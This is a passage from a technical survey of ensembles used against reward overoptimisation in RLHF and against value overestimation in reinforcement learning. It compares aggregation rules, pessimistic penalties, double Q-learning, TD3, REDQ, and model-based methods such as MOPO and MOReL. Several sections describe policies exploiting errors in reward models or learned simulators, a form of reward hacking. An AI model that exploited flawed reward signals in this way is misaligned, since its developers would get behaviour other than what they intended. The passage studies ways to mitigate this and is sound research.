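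The four members had an effective size of 1.56 on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. If the members are about equally accurate, this implies an error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56, so the effective size would stay below two however many similar members were added. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective size of only 1.09 to 1.16.

Increasing the ensemble from one member to four reduced the overestimation of the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Some of this improvement may have come from adding better models, because the single model was always the same DeBERTa model.

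The effective size of 1.5 is uncertain because the Llama-based reference model also makes mistakes. Its errors enter every member's estimated error, so they look like an error the members share. For example, if five members have independent errors of variance one and the reference has independent noise of the same variance, the members appear to have a correlation of 0.5 and an effective size of 1.67. The estimate can also be too high, because subtracting a reference that makes the same mistakes as the members hides those mistakes. When Afrin and Shihab compared two possible references from different model families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to quality on the latter.

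Maths problems with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. In another experiment, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and was right about 3% of the time. Five reward models then scored the answers. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, which was 2.8 percentage points more than the average from using each reward model alone (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

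More evidence comes from language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives nine judges an effective size of 2.18 and limits any number of similar judges to 2.6. Five judges already reached 1.96.

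All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Item difficulty explains little of this overlap, because the average correlation between judges' errors dropped to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement.

Kohli found similar effective sizes of 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of sentence pairs. The effective size was 1.99 on RewardBench, which is the most relevant of these tests to reward models because the judges pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

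The majority vote was 72.0% accurate on the first set of sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and a predicted 94% if the judges had been independent. In the other three tests, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points. We would need correct labels to identify the best judge, so an ensemble can still be a reasonable choice without them.

Larger panels have not done much better. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36, which gives an effective size of about 2.6. This panel did outperform every individual judge. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of sentence pairs as Kohli and obtained effective sizes of 1.97 to 2.23.

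Li and colleagues also show that the effective size of a panel depends on what it is meant to measure. When they compared the panel's mix of labels on each item with the mix given by human annotators, the 32 judges were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. They estimate that unlimited judges would be as accurate as 2.4 to 4.0 people. A measure of how varied the judges' errors are gave higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5, but variety alone is a poor guide to the benefit of averaging. They constructed a four-judge panel whose errors became 14% more varied by this measure while the squared error of its average rose by 25%.

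Choosing the most accurate models as members can raise the correlation between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective size fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

In the best-of-100 example, an effective size of 1.5 would reduce overestimation from 1.77 to 1.29 and raise true quality from 1.77 to 1.94. An effective size of two would reduce overestimation to 1.02 and raise true quality to 2.05. These estimates apply only while the correlation stays the same, and none of the studies measured it on responses from a policy trained against the ensemble. Such a policy moves towards responses that the mean score overrates, including those that every member overrates. The correlation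 measured before training may therefore understate the problem.

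## Rules for combining the members' scores

Averaging gives every member the same influence, including one that is badly wrong. If four of five members score a response correctly and the fifth overrates it by ten points, the mean is two points too high, and a policy trained on the mean will learn to produce more such responses. Other aggregation rules limit the influence of a single member or lower the reward when members disagree.

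### Five rules and an example

Let r₁, …, r_J be the members' scores for one response, m their mean and V their variance, which is the average squared distance from m. The common rules give the response the following reward:

- mean: m
- median: the middle score
- minimum, or worst-case optimisation: min(r₁, …, r_J)
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation: m − λV
- lower confidence bound: m − k√V, where √V is the standard deviation

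The developer chooses the positive numbers λ and k. The minimum and the two penalties are pessimistic, meaning they are designed to give a low estimate when the members disagree.

Suppose five members score three responses, A, B and C. The members agree closely about A, and one of them rates B far higher than the others do. C is a bad response that all five overrate. The table uses λ = 0.5 and k = 1.

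| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 6.0, 1.4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.14 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because of the single score of 6.0, while every other rule ranks A above B. All five rules rank C first, because the members agree on its score and no rule penalises it.

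The mean is the most accurate of the five rules when the members' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large. However, as Coste and colleagues point out, it gives no protection against one faulty member. In their PPO runs with 25% of the labels flipped, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with uncertainty-weighted optimisation at λ = 0.1.

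The median does not depend on how extreme an outlying score is, so one or two faulty members out of five cannot move it far. However, if the members' errors are independent and standard normal, the median of five is less accurate than the mean, with an error variance of 0.29 compared with 0.20. In the earlier best-of-100 example, using the median instead of the mean would lower the winner's true quality from 2.29 to 2.21. The median is also as likely to be too high as too low, so it is not pessimistic.

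The minimum needs no tuning and overestimates a response only if every member does. Five members with independent, symmetric errors all overestimate about one response in 32. If their errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5, close to what Afrin and Shihab measured, they all overestimate one in six. The main weakness is that a single member's error can give a good response a low score. The minimum also falls further below the true score as the ensemble grows. With independent standard normal errors, it is 1.16 points too low on average for five members and 1.87 for twenty.

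The two penalties let the developer choose how pessimistic to be. In the table, any λ above 0.03 or k above 0.06 puts A ahead of B. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so a good value of k still works if we double all the scores. Doubling the scores quadruples the variance, so the developer would need to halve λ.

Both penalties are as large for an unusually high score as for an equally unusual low one. Suppose four members score a response 2.5 and the fifth scores it 7.5. The mean is 3.5, the variance is 4 and both rules return 1.5. They therefore rank the response below A, even though every member scores it higher than A. The mean, median and minimum always rank one response above another if every member does.

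### Centring and scaling the scores

These comparisons make sense only if the members' scores share a zero point, but training on preference data leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores for each prompt. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, but they can change the rankings the other rules produce.

For example, suppose the fourth member in the table lowers its scores for both A and B by five points. It still scores B four points above A, but its scores are now −3.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The minimum now ranks B higher, at 0.9 against −3.0 for A. The variance of A's scores rises from 0.004 to 4.0 and that of B's falls from 3.8 to 0.03, so both penalties rank B higher as well. The median still ranks A higher here, but when the constants are very different, it gives the same ranking as the member whose constant is in the middle.

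The term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the loss to remove these constants is

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. If a model scores the preferred response two points higher, the scores become 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* describes this as a crucial step that developers often overlook, because arbitrary constants can make the standard deviation large even when the members agree on every preference.

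The term fixes the zero point only for the pairs in the training data, so the members may still have different offsets on a new prompt. One remedy is to sample several responses to the prompt and subtract each member's average score from its own scores before combining them. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies and treats each as an implicit reward model, similarly measures rewards relative to the average of a group of sampled responses. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, but if it does so only after the ensemble has taken a minimum, the offsets have already determined which member supplies the score.

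Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have no free additive constant in their scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues combine these scores without adjustment.

Members' scores can also differ in scale. The Bradley–Terry model should fix the scale, since a one-point lead always means a 73% chance of being preferred, but a member that trains for longer or overfits its data may give more extreme scores. Suppose two centred members rank responses identically, but one gives scores between −1 and 1 and the other between −3 and 3. The minimum then comes from the first member on good responses and the second on bad ones, and the penalties treat the difference in scale as uncertainty. Dividing each member's centred scores by their standard deviation on a common set of responses removes this difference, but it can also amplify a poor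 member whose scores vary little and mostly reflect noise.

### Why a low estimate guards against overestimation

Suppose that for every response y, the estimated reward r̂(y) is within u(y) of the gold reward r*(y). Then L(y) = r̂(y) − u(y) is a lower bound on the gold reward. If ŷ is the response with the highest lower bound and y* is the best response, then

r*(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − 2u(y*).

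The first inequality shows that our estimate of the chosen response's reward is never too high. The whole chain shows that the reward we lose is at most twice the uncertainty about the best response. Large errors on other responses do no harm, however many there are.

If we instead choose the response with the highest r̂, the loss can be as large as u(y*) + u(ŷ). The second term, the uncertainty about the selected response, tends to be large because selection favours responses whose reward is overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where the uncertainty is large.

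The argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain that such a policy may do badly because the data don't cover the best actions, or because a poorly covered bad action looks good by chance. Pessimism removes the second problem, but they prove that no method can remove the first, because the data lack the necessary information. For multi-step decisions, *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound with the same factor of two, summing the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

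In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend the theory to rewards learned from preferences. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For any number of comparisons n, they construct a problem in which the policy that maximises the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 of reward on average. Under the same assumptions about coverage, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from a term for the confidence level.

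These results hold when u(y) is a valid bound, but disagreement within an ensemble is only an estimate of such a bound. For response C in the table, the estimated uncertainty is zero even though all the members are wrong. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, and none was consistently the best.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves that the minimum gives a valid lower bound for one kind of ensemble. The method splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains one policy on each part with a variant of direct preference optimisation. Each policy πᵢ implies a reward of β·log(πᵢ/π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. The method centres each member's implied rewards on the responses to the same prompt in the other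 members' data, then takes the minimum across members.

With enough members, the result is very likely to understate how much better a response is than the average response in the data. The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and needs at least

3.5 · log(|X|·|A|² / δ)

members, where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of responses and δ the accepted probability of failure. Ten prompts with ten possible responses and a 5% chance of failure would already require 35 members. But each member learns from only its own share of the data, so a larger ensemble has less accurate members. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest ensemble that is reliably pessimistic.

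In experiments on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, two or three members were enough for the trained policy's win rate against the starting model to rise and then hold steady. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell. The ensemble runs used an approximation that combines the members one token at a time.

The exact method samples from the best policy for the minimum reward under a KL penalty, without training a policy on that reward. The best policy gives each response the lowest probability that any member assigns it, after adjusting for the centring and rescaling. The system draws a response from one member and is less likely to accept it when another member assigns it a low probability. Sampling takes longer on prompts where the members disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know"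 when too many attempts fail.

### Putting uncertainty into the policy update

Instead of lowering the reward of uncertain responses, training can limit how far the policy moves towards them. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·V(x, y)·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

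where r is the ensemble's mean score. A response therefore needs a larger reward to gain the same increase in probability if the members disagree about it.

Banerjee and colleagues state that the best policy is proportional to π₀·exp(r/(βV)), and compare r/V to the Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's return relative to its risk. This formula is exact only if all responses to a prompt have the same variance. Otherwise, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

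π = π₀ · exp((r − μ)/(βV) − 1),

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The difference matters because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. If two responses both have a reward of −2, with variances of 1 and 4, the simpler formula favours the uncertain one. In the exact solution, μ absorbs any constant added to the rewards, and the more certain response is favoured. If the two start out equally likely and β = 1, its probability rises from 50% to 74% although the rewards are equal.

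They also prove that weighting by variance makes it less likely, or at least no more likely, that the trained policy is worse than the starting policy. The proof replaces the KL divergence with squared changes in probability and assumes independent normal errors with known variances. The reason is easiest to see if we ignore the requirement that probabilities be non-negative and sum to one. The unweighted policy then changes each response's probability in proportion to its estimated reward, and the weighted policy in proportion to the estimated reward divided by the variance. If r is the true reward of each response and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy is

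- unweighted: Φ(−Σr² / √(Σr²V))
- weighted: Φ(−√(Σr²/V))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted value never exceeds the unweighted one. The two are equal when all the variances are equal, so the method helps most when uncertainty differs widely between responses. In an example with three possible responses, weighting by variance reduced the chance of ending up worse from 39% to 0.15%.

To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 against an ensemble of ten reward models and used a separate, larger reward model as the gold reward. They trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. Their average gold rewards, 0.34 and 0.31, were not significantly different, but only 5% of the weighted policies were worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the others. Part of this reduction may come from the overall strength of the penalty, because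 the ordinary penalty had a fixed weight of one and the average variance may have been higher or lower.

AdvPO, an earlier method from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024), applies pessimism to the policy as a whole. It uses a single reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of its final-layer features. The comparison data determine some of these weights more precisely than others, which defines a region of plausible weights. AdvPO trains the policy to do well under the least favourable weights in that region.

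It also subtracts the reward that the same weights give to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses. The worst case then lowers the policy's estimated advantage by

b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where b sets the size of the region and the matrix M summarises the features in the comparison data. The reduction is small if the policy differs from the reference responses only in ways that the data cover well.

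AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response because the same weights must apply to all responses. The same distinction exists for ensembles. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 3, and another scores them 3 and 1. Taking the minimum for each response gives an average of 1, although both members give the pair an average of 2. If the policy instead maximises the lowest of the members' averages, the estimate is 2.

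Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with PPO that also subtracted the reward of reference responses, so the two methods differed mainly in AdvPO's pessimism. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and human raters, AdvPO won 35.5% and lost 25% on dialogue, and won 55% and lost 39% on summaries. It also beat an ensemble with a penalty on each response, but that ensemble used three 3-billion-parameter models, while AdvPO's reward model had 7 billion parameters.

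### The cost of too much pessimism

Members disagree most about responses unlike those in their training data, and some of these responses are very good. Suppose an unusual response has a true quality of 3.0 and the five members score it 4.5, 1.5, 4.0, 1.0 and 4.0. The mean equals the true quality. With the settings used in the table, the minimum is 1.0, uncertainty-weighted optimisation gives 1.95 and the lower confidence bound gives 1.55. All three rules rank the response below A, so if A's true quality is 2.0, they favour a response that is a full point worse.

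The bound of 2u(y*) accounts for this loss and grows with the penalty. A penalty large enough to cover every possible error would make the bound valid but useless, since the policy would have little reason to move away from familiar responses. The best penalty is therefore the smallest that still covers the errors. Developers cannot check this directly without knowing the true rewards, so they usually tune λ or k by experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum, a strongly pessimistic rule, performed worse overall than the other rules.

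Pessimism also prevents the policy from discovering that an unusual response is good. If the policy avoids such responses, raters never see them and the members continue to disagree. A penalty for disagreement makes sense once the data are fixed, but developers who can collect new comparisons during training may want to add a bonus for disagreement instead, since new feedback can correct the reward model. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses such a bonus so that the policy visits states where the reward models are uncertain, then retrains them on new preferences. Jin and colleagues note that their pessimistic penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

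## Ensembles of value functions and of learned environments

Researchers encountered overestimation in reinforcement learning for games and robots long before they trained language models on human preferences. There, an agent takes many actions in a row, and the reward for an action may come much later. The agent therefore needs a surrogate model of long-run value, of the environment, or of both. Errors in these surrogates can build up from one step to the next, so overestimation can grow much larger than when we pick one response from a list.

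### Q-learning and the repeated maximum

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

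r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The target depends on the algorithm's own estimates, a practice known as bootstrapping.

The maximum tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated, just as in the optimiser's curse. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. Suppose that all m actions in the next state are equally good and that the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest error is below x with probability ((x + e)/(2e))^m, so it averages e(m − 1)/(m + 1). The target is therefore too high on average by

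γe(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With five actions, this is two-thirds of γe. The formula is an upper bound when the actions differ in value, and the overestimation disappears if the best action's value is so far above the others that its range of error does not overlap with theirs.

In Q-learning, each inflated target raises an estimate that later targets use. Suppose every state is much like the next and each update brings fresh errors. The overestimation b then settles where b = γ(b + e(m − 1)/(m + 1)), which gives

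b = γe(m − 1) / ((m + 1)(1 − γ)).

With five actions, e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a single update adds 0.066, but the total reaches 6.6, which is 66 times the largest possible error in one estimate.

Overestimation does harm only when it is uneven, but Thrun and Schwartz show that a small amount of unevenness is enough. On the best path to a goal, estimated values must rise as the agent gets closer, but discounting leaves only small differences between neighbouring states. For a path of 60 steps with five actions per state and a reward of 1 at the goal, they expect Q-learning to fail if e exceeds 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. This holds even if all the later values on the path are correct.

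They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle. Their most successful method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one neural-network design, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) examined how common overestimation was in larger systems, which had been unclear. It studied DQN, a neural network that had learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. The paper compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted rewards its policy earned, and found overestimation in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores dropped as the estimates rose sharply, but in Pong, DQN played optimally despite slight overestimation.

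The same work gives a lower bound on overestimation that holds even if the estimation errors are not independent. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The bound holds whatever causes the errors, including when a network fits its training data perfectly but is wrong between the training points.

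### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

The first remedy was to stop using the same estimate for two jobs. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) keeps two value functions, Q_A and Q_B, and uses each new experience to update one of them, chosen at random. An update of Q_A has two steps:

1. Find the action a* with the highest value in the next state according to Q_A.
2. Set the target to r + γ·Q_B(s′, a*).

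An error that led Q_A to select a* has no effect on Q_B if the two sets of errors are independent. On average, Q_B then gives the true value of a*, which cannot exceed the value of the best action. This removes the overestimation but causes underestimation if Q_A sometimes picks an inferior action.

Van Hasselt tested this on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 kinds of one-dollar bet, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The errors were nearly uniform across the bets, but the agent still preferred to gamble because walking away was worth zero. Double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner.

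Training two networks on Atari games would have taken a lot of compute in 2015, so van Hasselt and colleagues used a second estimate that DQN already had. To keep training stable, DQN computes its targets with an older copy of its network, refreshed every 10,000 steps. Their Double DQN selects the action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy. The median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

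But a network and its own recent copy share most of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists in Double DQN for this reason. They trained two value functions with the original double Q-learning method, which lowered overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. The two functions shared some layers, so even partial separation helped. The researchers also made fewer updates per unit of experience and refreshed the older copies less often.

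### The minimum of two critics

A robot that sets the force of each motor has infinitely many possible actions, so no algorithm can compare them one by one. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy, the actor, to output actions to which a value network, the critic, assigns high values. These methods don't take an explicit maximum over actions, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that overestimation still arises under mild conditions. A small policy update that follows the critic raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the ideal update would, and raises the true value at most as much.

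Double DQN's remedy barely helped here because the policy changes slowly, so the current network and its older copy give almost the same estimates. Two separately trained critics worked better, but they still learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. As a result, in some states the second critic's estimate was even higher than the first's, which was already too high.

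Fujimoto and colleagues solved this by taking the lower value. Their algorithm, TD3, trains both critics towards the target

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the policy's action in s′ with a little noise added. TD3 also updates the policy only half as often as the critics, so that their errors can shrink first.

Taking the minimum can underestimate values, but they considered this a much smaller problem than overestimation. The policy learns to choose overestimated actions, whose values then inflate the targets for earlier states. It learns to avoid underestimated actions, so those errors mostly don't spread. The minimum also favours states where the critics' estimates vary little, because the expected minimum falls as the variance rises.

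TD3 matched or beat the other algorithms tested on seven simulated control tasks. Removing only the minimum cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d, a two-legged one. On HalfCheetah, however, removing it raised the return slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, so the benefit depends on the task. A 2025 thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, still builds on TD3 and notes that no competing method has proved consistently better.

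### From overestimation to underestimation

Two critics are an arbitrary number, and Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, worked out what happens with more. Their algorithm keeps J value functions, takes the minimum for each action, and then takes the maximum over actions:

r + γ · max over a′ of min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_J(s′, a′)).

Taking the minimum over the ensemble lowers the value estimate, while taking the maximum over actions raises it. For any one action, the minimum of J independent errors, each uniform between −e and e, averages −e(J − 1)/(J + 1). The maximum over m actions then selects the action with the highest minimum.

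To find the net effect, write an error x as e(1 − 2y), so that y runs from 1 at the lowest possible error to 0 at the highest. One error exceeds x with probability y, and all J of an action's errors exceed it with probability y^J. The winning minimum is therefore below x with probability (1 − y^J)^m if the actions are equally good. Averaging over this distribution gives a bias of γe(1 − 2t), where

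t = ∫₀¹ (1 − y^J)^m dy = [1/(1 + 1/J)] · [2/(2 + 1/J)] · … · [m/(m + 1/J)].

With one member, t = 1/(m + 1) and the formula reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's. As the number of members grows without limit, t approaches 1 and the bias approaches −γe. The table gives the bias as a multiple of γe.

| Members J | 2 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
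| 2 | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −0.52 | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

Three members almost exactly cancel the bias with five actions, and four do so with ten. With 100 actions, about seven members are needed. These numbers assume that errors are independent and that all actions are equally good. If the members' errors are correlated, the ensemble behaves like a smaller one, so more members are needed. Real differences between actions reduce the bias from taking the maximum, so fewer are needed.

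Splitting the data between members also makes each member's errors larger, because each one learns from less data. Lan and colleagues calculate that the minimum of their estimates varies more than a single estimate trained on all the data when there are fewer than eight members.

Zero bias isn't always the best target. Lan and colleagues built a small problem in which the agent can stop at once with a reward of zero, or move to a second state with eight actions whose rewards are very noisy. When the noisy rewards averaged 0.1, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because overestimation drew the agent towards the noisy state. Double Q-learning underestimated that state and settled on the wrong policy. When the rewards averaged −0.1, the order reversed and double Q-learning was fastest. Overestimation acts as a crude exploration bonus, which helps only if the uncertain option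 turns out to be good.

### Separating bias from variance

In Maxmin Q-learning a single number, J, controls both the bias and the variance of the targets. A developer who adds members to reduce noise also makes the values more pessimistic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, separated the two with an algorithm called REDQ. It works as follows:

1. Train ten critics from different random starting weights.
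2. For each update, draw two of the ten at random and use the minimum of their values in the target.
3. Train all ten critics towards that target.
4. Train the policy to maximise the mean of all ten.

If the critics' errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the expected minimum of any two critics is the same, however many others there are. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected bias of an update therefore depends only on the number of critics drawn. The total number of critics controls the variance of their mean. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, likewise states that the ensemble reduces variance and the minimum reduces overestimation.

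REDQ was designed to make 20 updates for every action in the environment, while standard methods made one. So many updates on so little data normally make the bias build up quickly. Chen and colleagues measured the bias by running each policy and subtracting the rewards it earned from the estimated values. They looked at both the average bias and how much it varied between states.

On the Ant task, a standard algorithm with two critics had a large and very uneven bias at this intensity. Averaging an ensemble without taking a minimum evened out the bias and sped up learning, but REDQ did better than both, with a small, nearly constant underestimation. When the minimum was taken over the whole ensemble with more than three critics, the values became strongly negative, the error accumulated and training became unstable.

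Across four tasks, REDQ scored on average 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end. MBPO was a leading algorithm that used a learned model of the environment, and REDQ had between 26% and 70% as many parameters. Training ten critics still took a lot of computation, and *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) aimed to get the same benefit from a smaller ensemble.

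### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can act in its environment will eventually try an overestimated action and receive less reward than predicted, which corrects the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try actions missing from the dataset, so nothing corrects its errors about them.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that a very large ensemble could solve much of this problem by itself. They increased the number of critics in soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses the minimum of two critics, to N. With enough critics, this SAC-N outperformed the previous best method on various tasks, even though that method penalised unfamiliar actions.

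The minimum acts as such a penalty because the critics' values are close together for actions in the data and spread out for other actions. If the values for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their minimum averages about μ − 0.6σ for two critics, μ − 1.5σ for ten and μ − 3σ for 500. Adding critics is therefore like raising k in a lower confidence bound, but it takes much more computation. One task, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop from mediocre example data, needed 500 critics for stable learning.

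An and colleagues traced this to the gradients of the critics, meaning the direction in which each critic's value rises fastest as the action changes. Suppose all critics give the same value to an action a from the data. If we move a short distance k in direction w, the variance of their values is approximately

k² · wᵀ · Var(∇Q) · w,

where Var(∇Q) is the covariance matrix of the critics' gradients at a. If the gradients are nearly parallel, the variance is close to zero in some directions, and the policy can move that way without any penalty. For instance, two critics with slopes of 1.0 and 1.1 in some direction differ by only 0.05 after a move of 0.5, although both may be badly wrong. With slopes of 1 and −1, they would differ by 1.

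Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises similarity between their gradients. This makes the critics disagree when the policy moves outside the data in any direction, and cuts the number of critics needed to about a tenth, from 500 to 50 on the hopping task. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from SAC-N, notes that it often needs a large ensemble, and credits EDAC's diversity with better uncertainty estimates and more reliable learning.

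### Policies trained in a learned environment

Instead of learning values, an agent can learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Once trained, the model serves as a simulator in which the policy can practise without causing wear on a physical robot.

A policy trained in a learned environment can learn to exploit the model's errors. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) found that policies trained in a single neural-network model often moved into regions with little data, where the predictions were wrong in the policy's favour. The usual defences against overfitting were not enough, because they keep the model accurate on states like those in the training data, and optimisation leads the policy away from such states. Testing the policy from new starting points in the same model didn't solve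 the problem either, because the model repeated its mistakes.

Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, replaces the single model with an ensemble. All members learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights and in the order of the training examples. Training then alternates between the real environment and the learned one:

1. Collect data in the real environment and train every model on all the data so far.
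2. Let the policy practise in imagined trajectories, with a randomly chosen model predicting each step.
3. After every five policy updates, count the models in which the policy has improved. Carry on while the share is above 70%, and otherwise allow a few more updates before returning to the first step.

Choosing a model at random at each step makes it hard for the policy to exploit any one model. If a trick works in only one of five models and must succeed for ten steps in a row, the chance that the right model is chosen every time is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Random choice doesn't protect against a trick that works in all five models. ME-TRPO matched the best methods that don't use a learned environment, with about 100 times less real data.

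PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses an ensemble to plan instead of training a policy. Each member predicts a probability distribution over next states, so the system can distinguish randomness in the environment from disagreement due to lack of data. At every step, PETS simulates many sequences of actions across the members, finds the one with the highest average return and carries out only its first action. On HalfCheetah it needed 8 times less data than SAC and 125 times less than PPO.

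Another way to limit errors is to keep the simulated trajectories short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that MBPO starts each trajectory from a state the agent visited in the real environment and follows the model for only a few steps. Small errors then have fewer steps in which to move the simulation away from the data.

ME-TRPO cannot return to the real environment when the dataset is fixed. Two algorithms from 2020 made the learned environment pessimistic instead. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward of each imagined step. The penalty is proportional to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state. In one test, the data showed a simulated cheetah running, while the new task rewarded it for jumping as it ran. MOPO's policy scored higher than the best trajectory in the data, which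 an algorithm that only imitates the data could not have done.

MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, ends an imagined trajectory with a large negative reward if any two ensemble members' predictions for the next state differ by more than a set distance. It achieved the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset.

MOPO and MOReL treat trajectories through uncertain states differently. Suppose an imagined trajectory earns 1 per step for ten steps, and the ensemble members disagree from the fifth step onward. With a MOPO penalty of 0.3 per uncertain step, the trajectory is still worth 8.2, and the policy will take it if the alternatives earn less. MOReL counts at most the 4 points from the first four steps, then subtracts the final penalty. MOReL is safer if the predictions beyond the threshold are worthless, but it also rules out good states that can only be reached through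 uncertain ones.

### Surrogates for design

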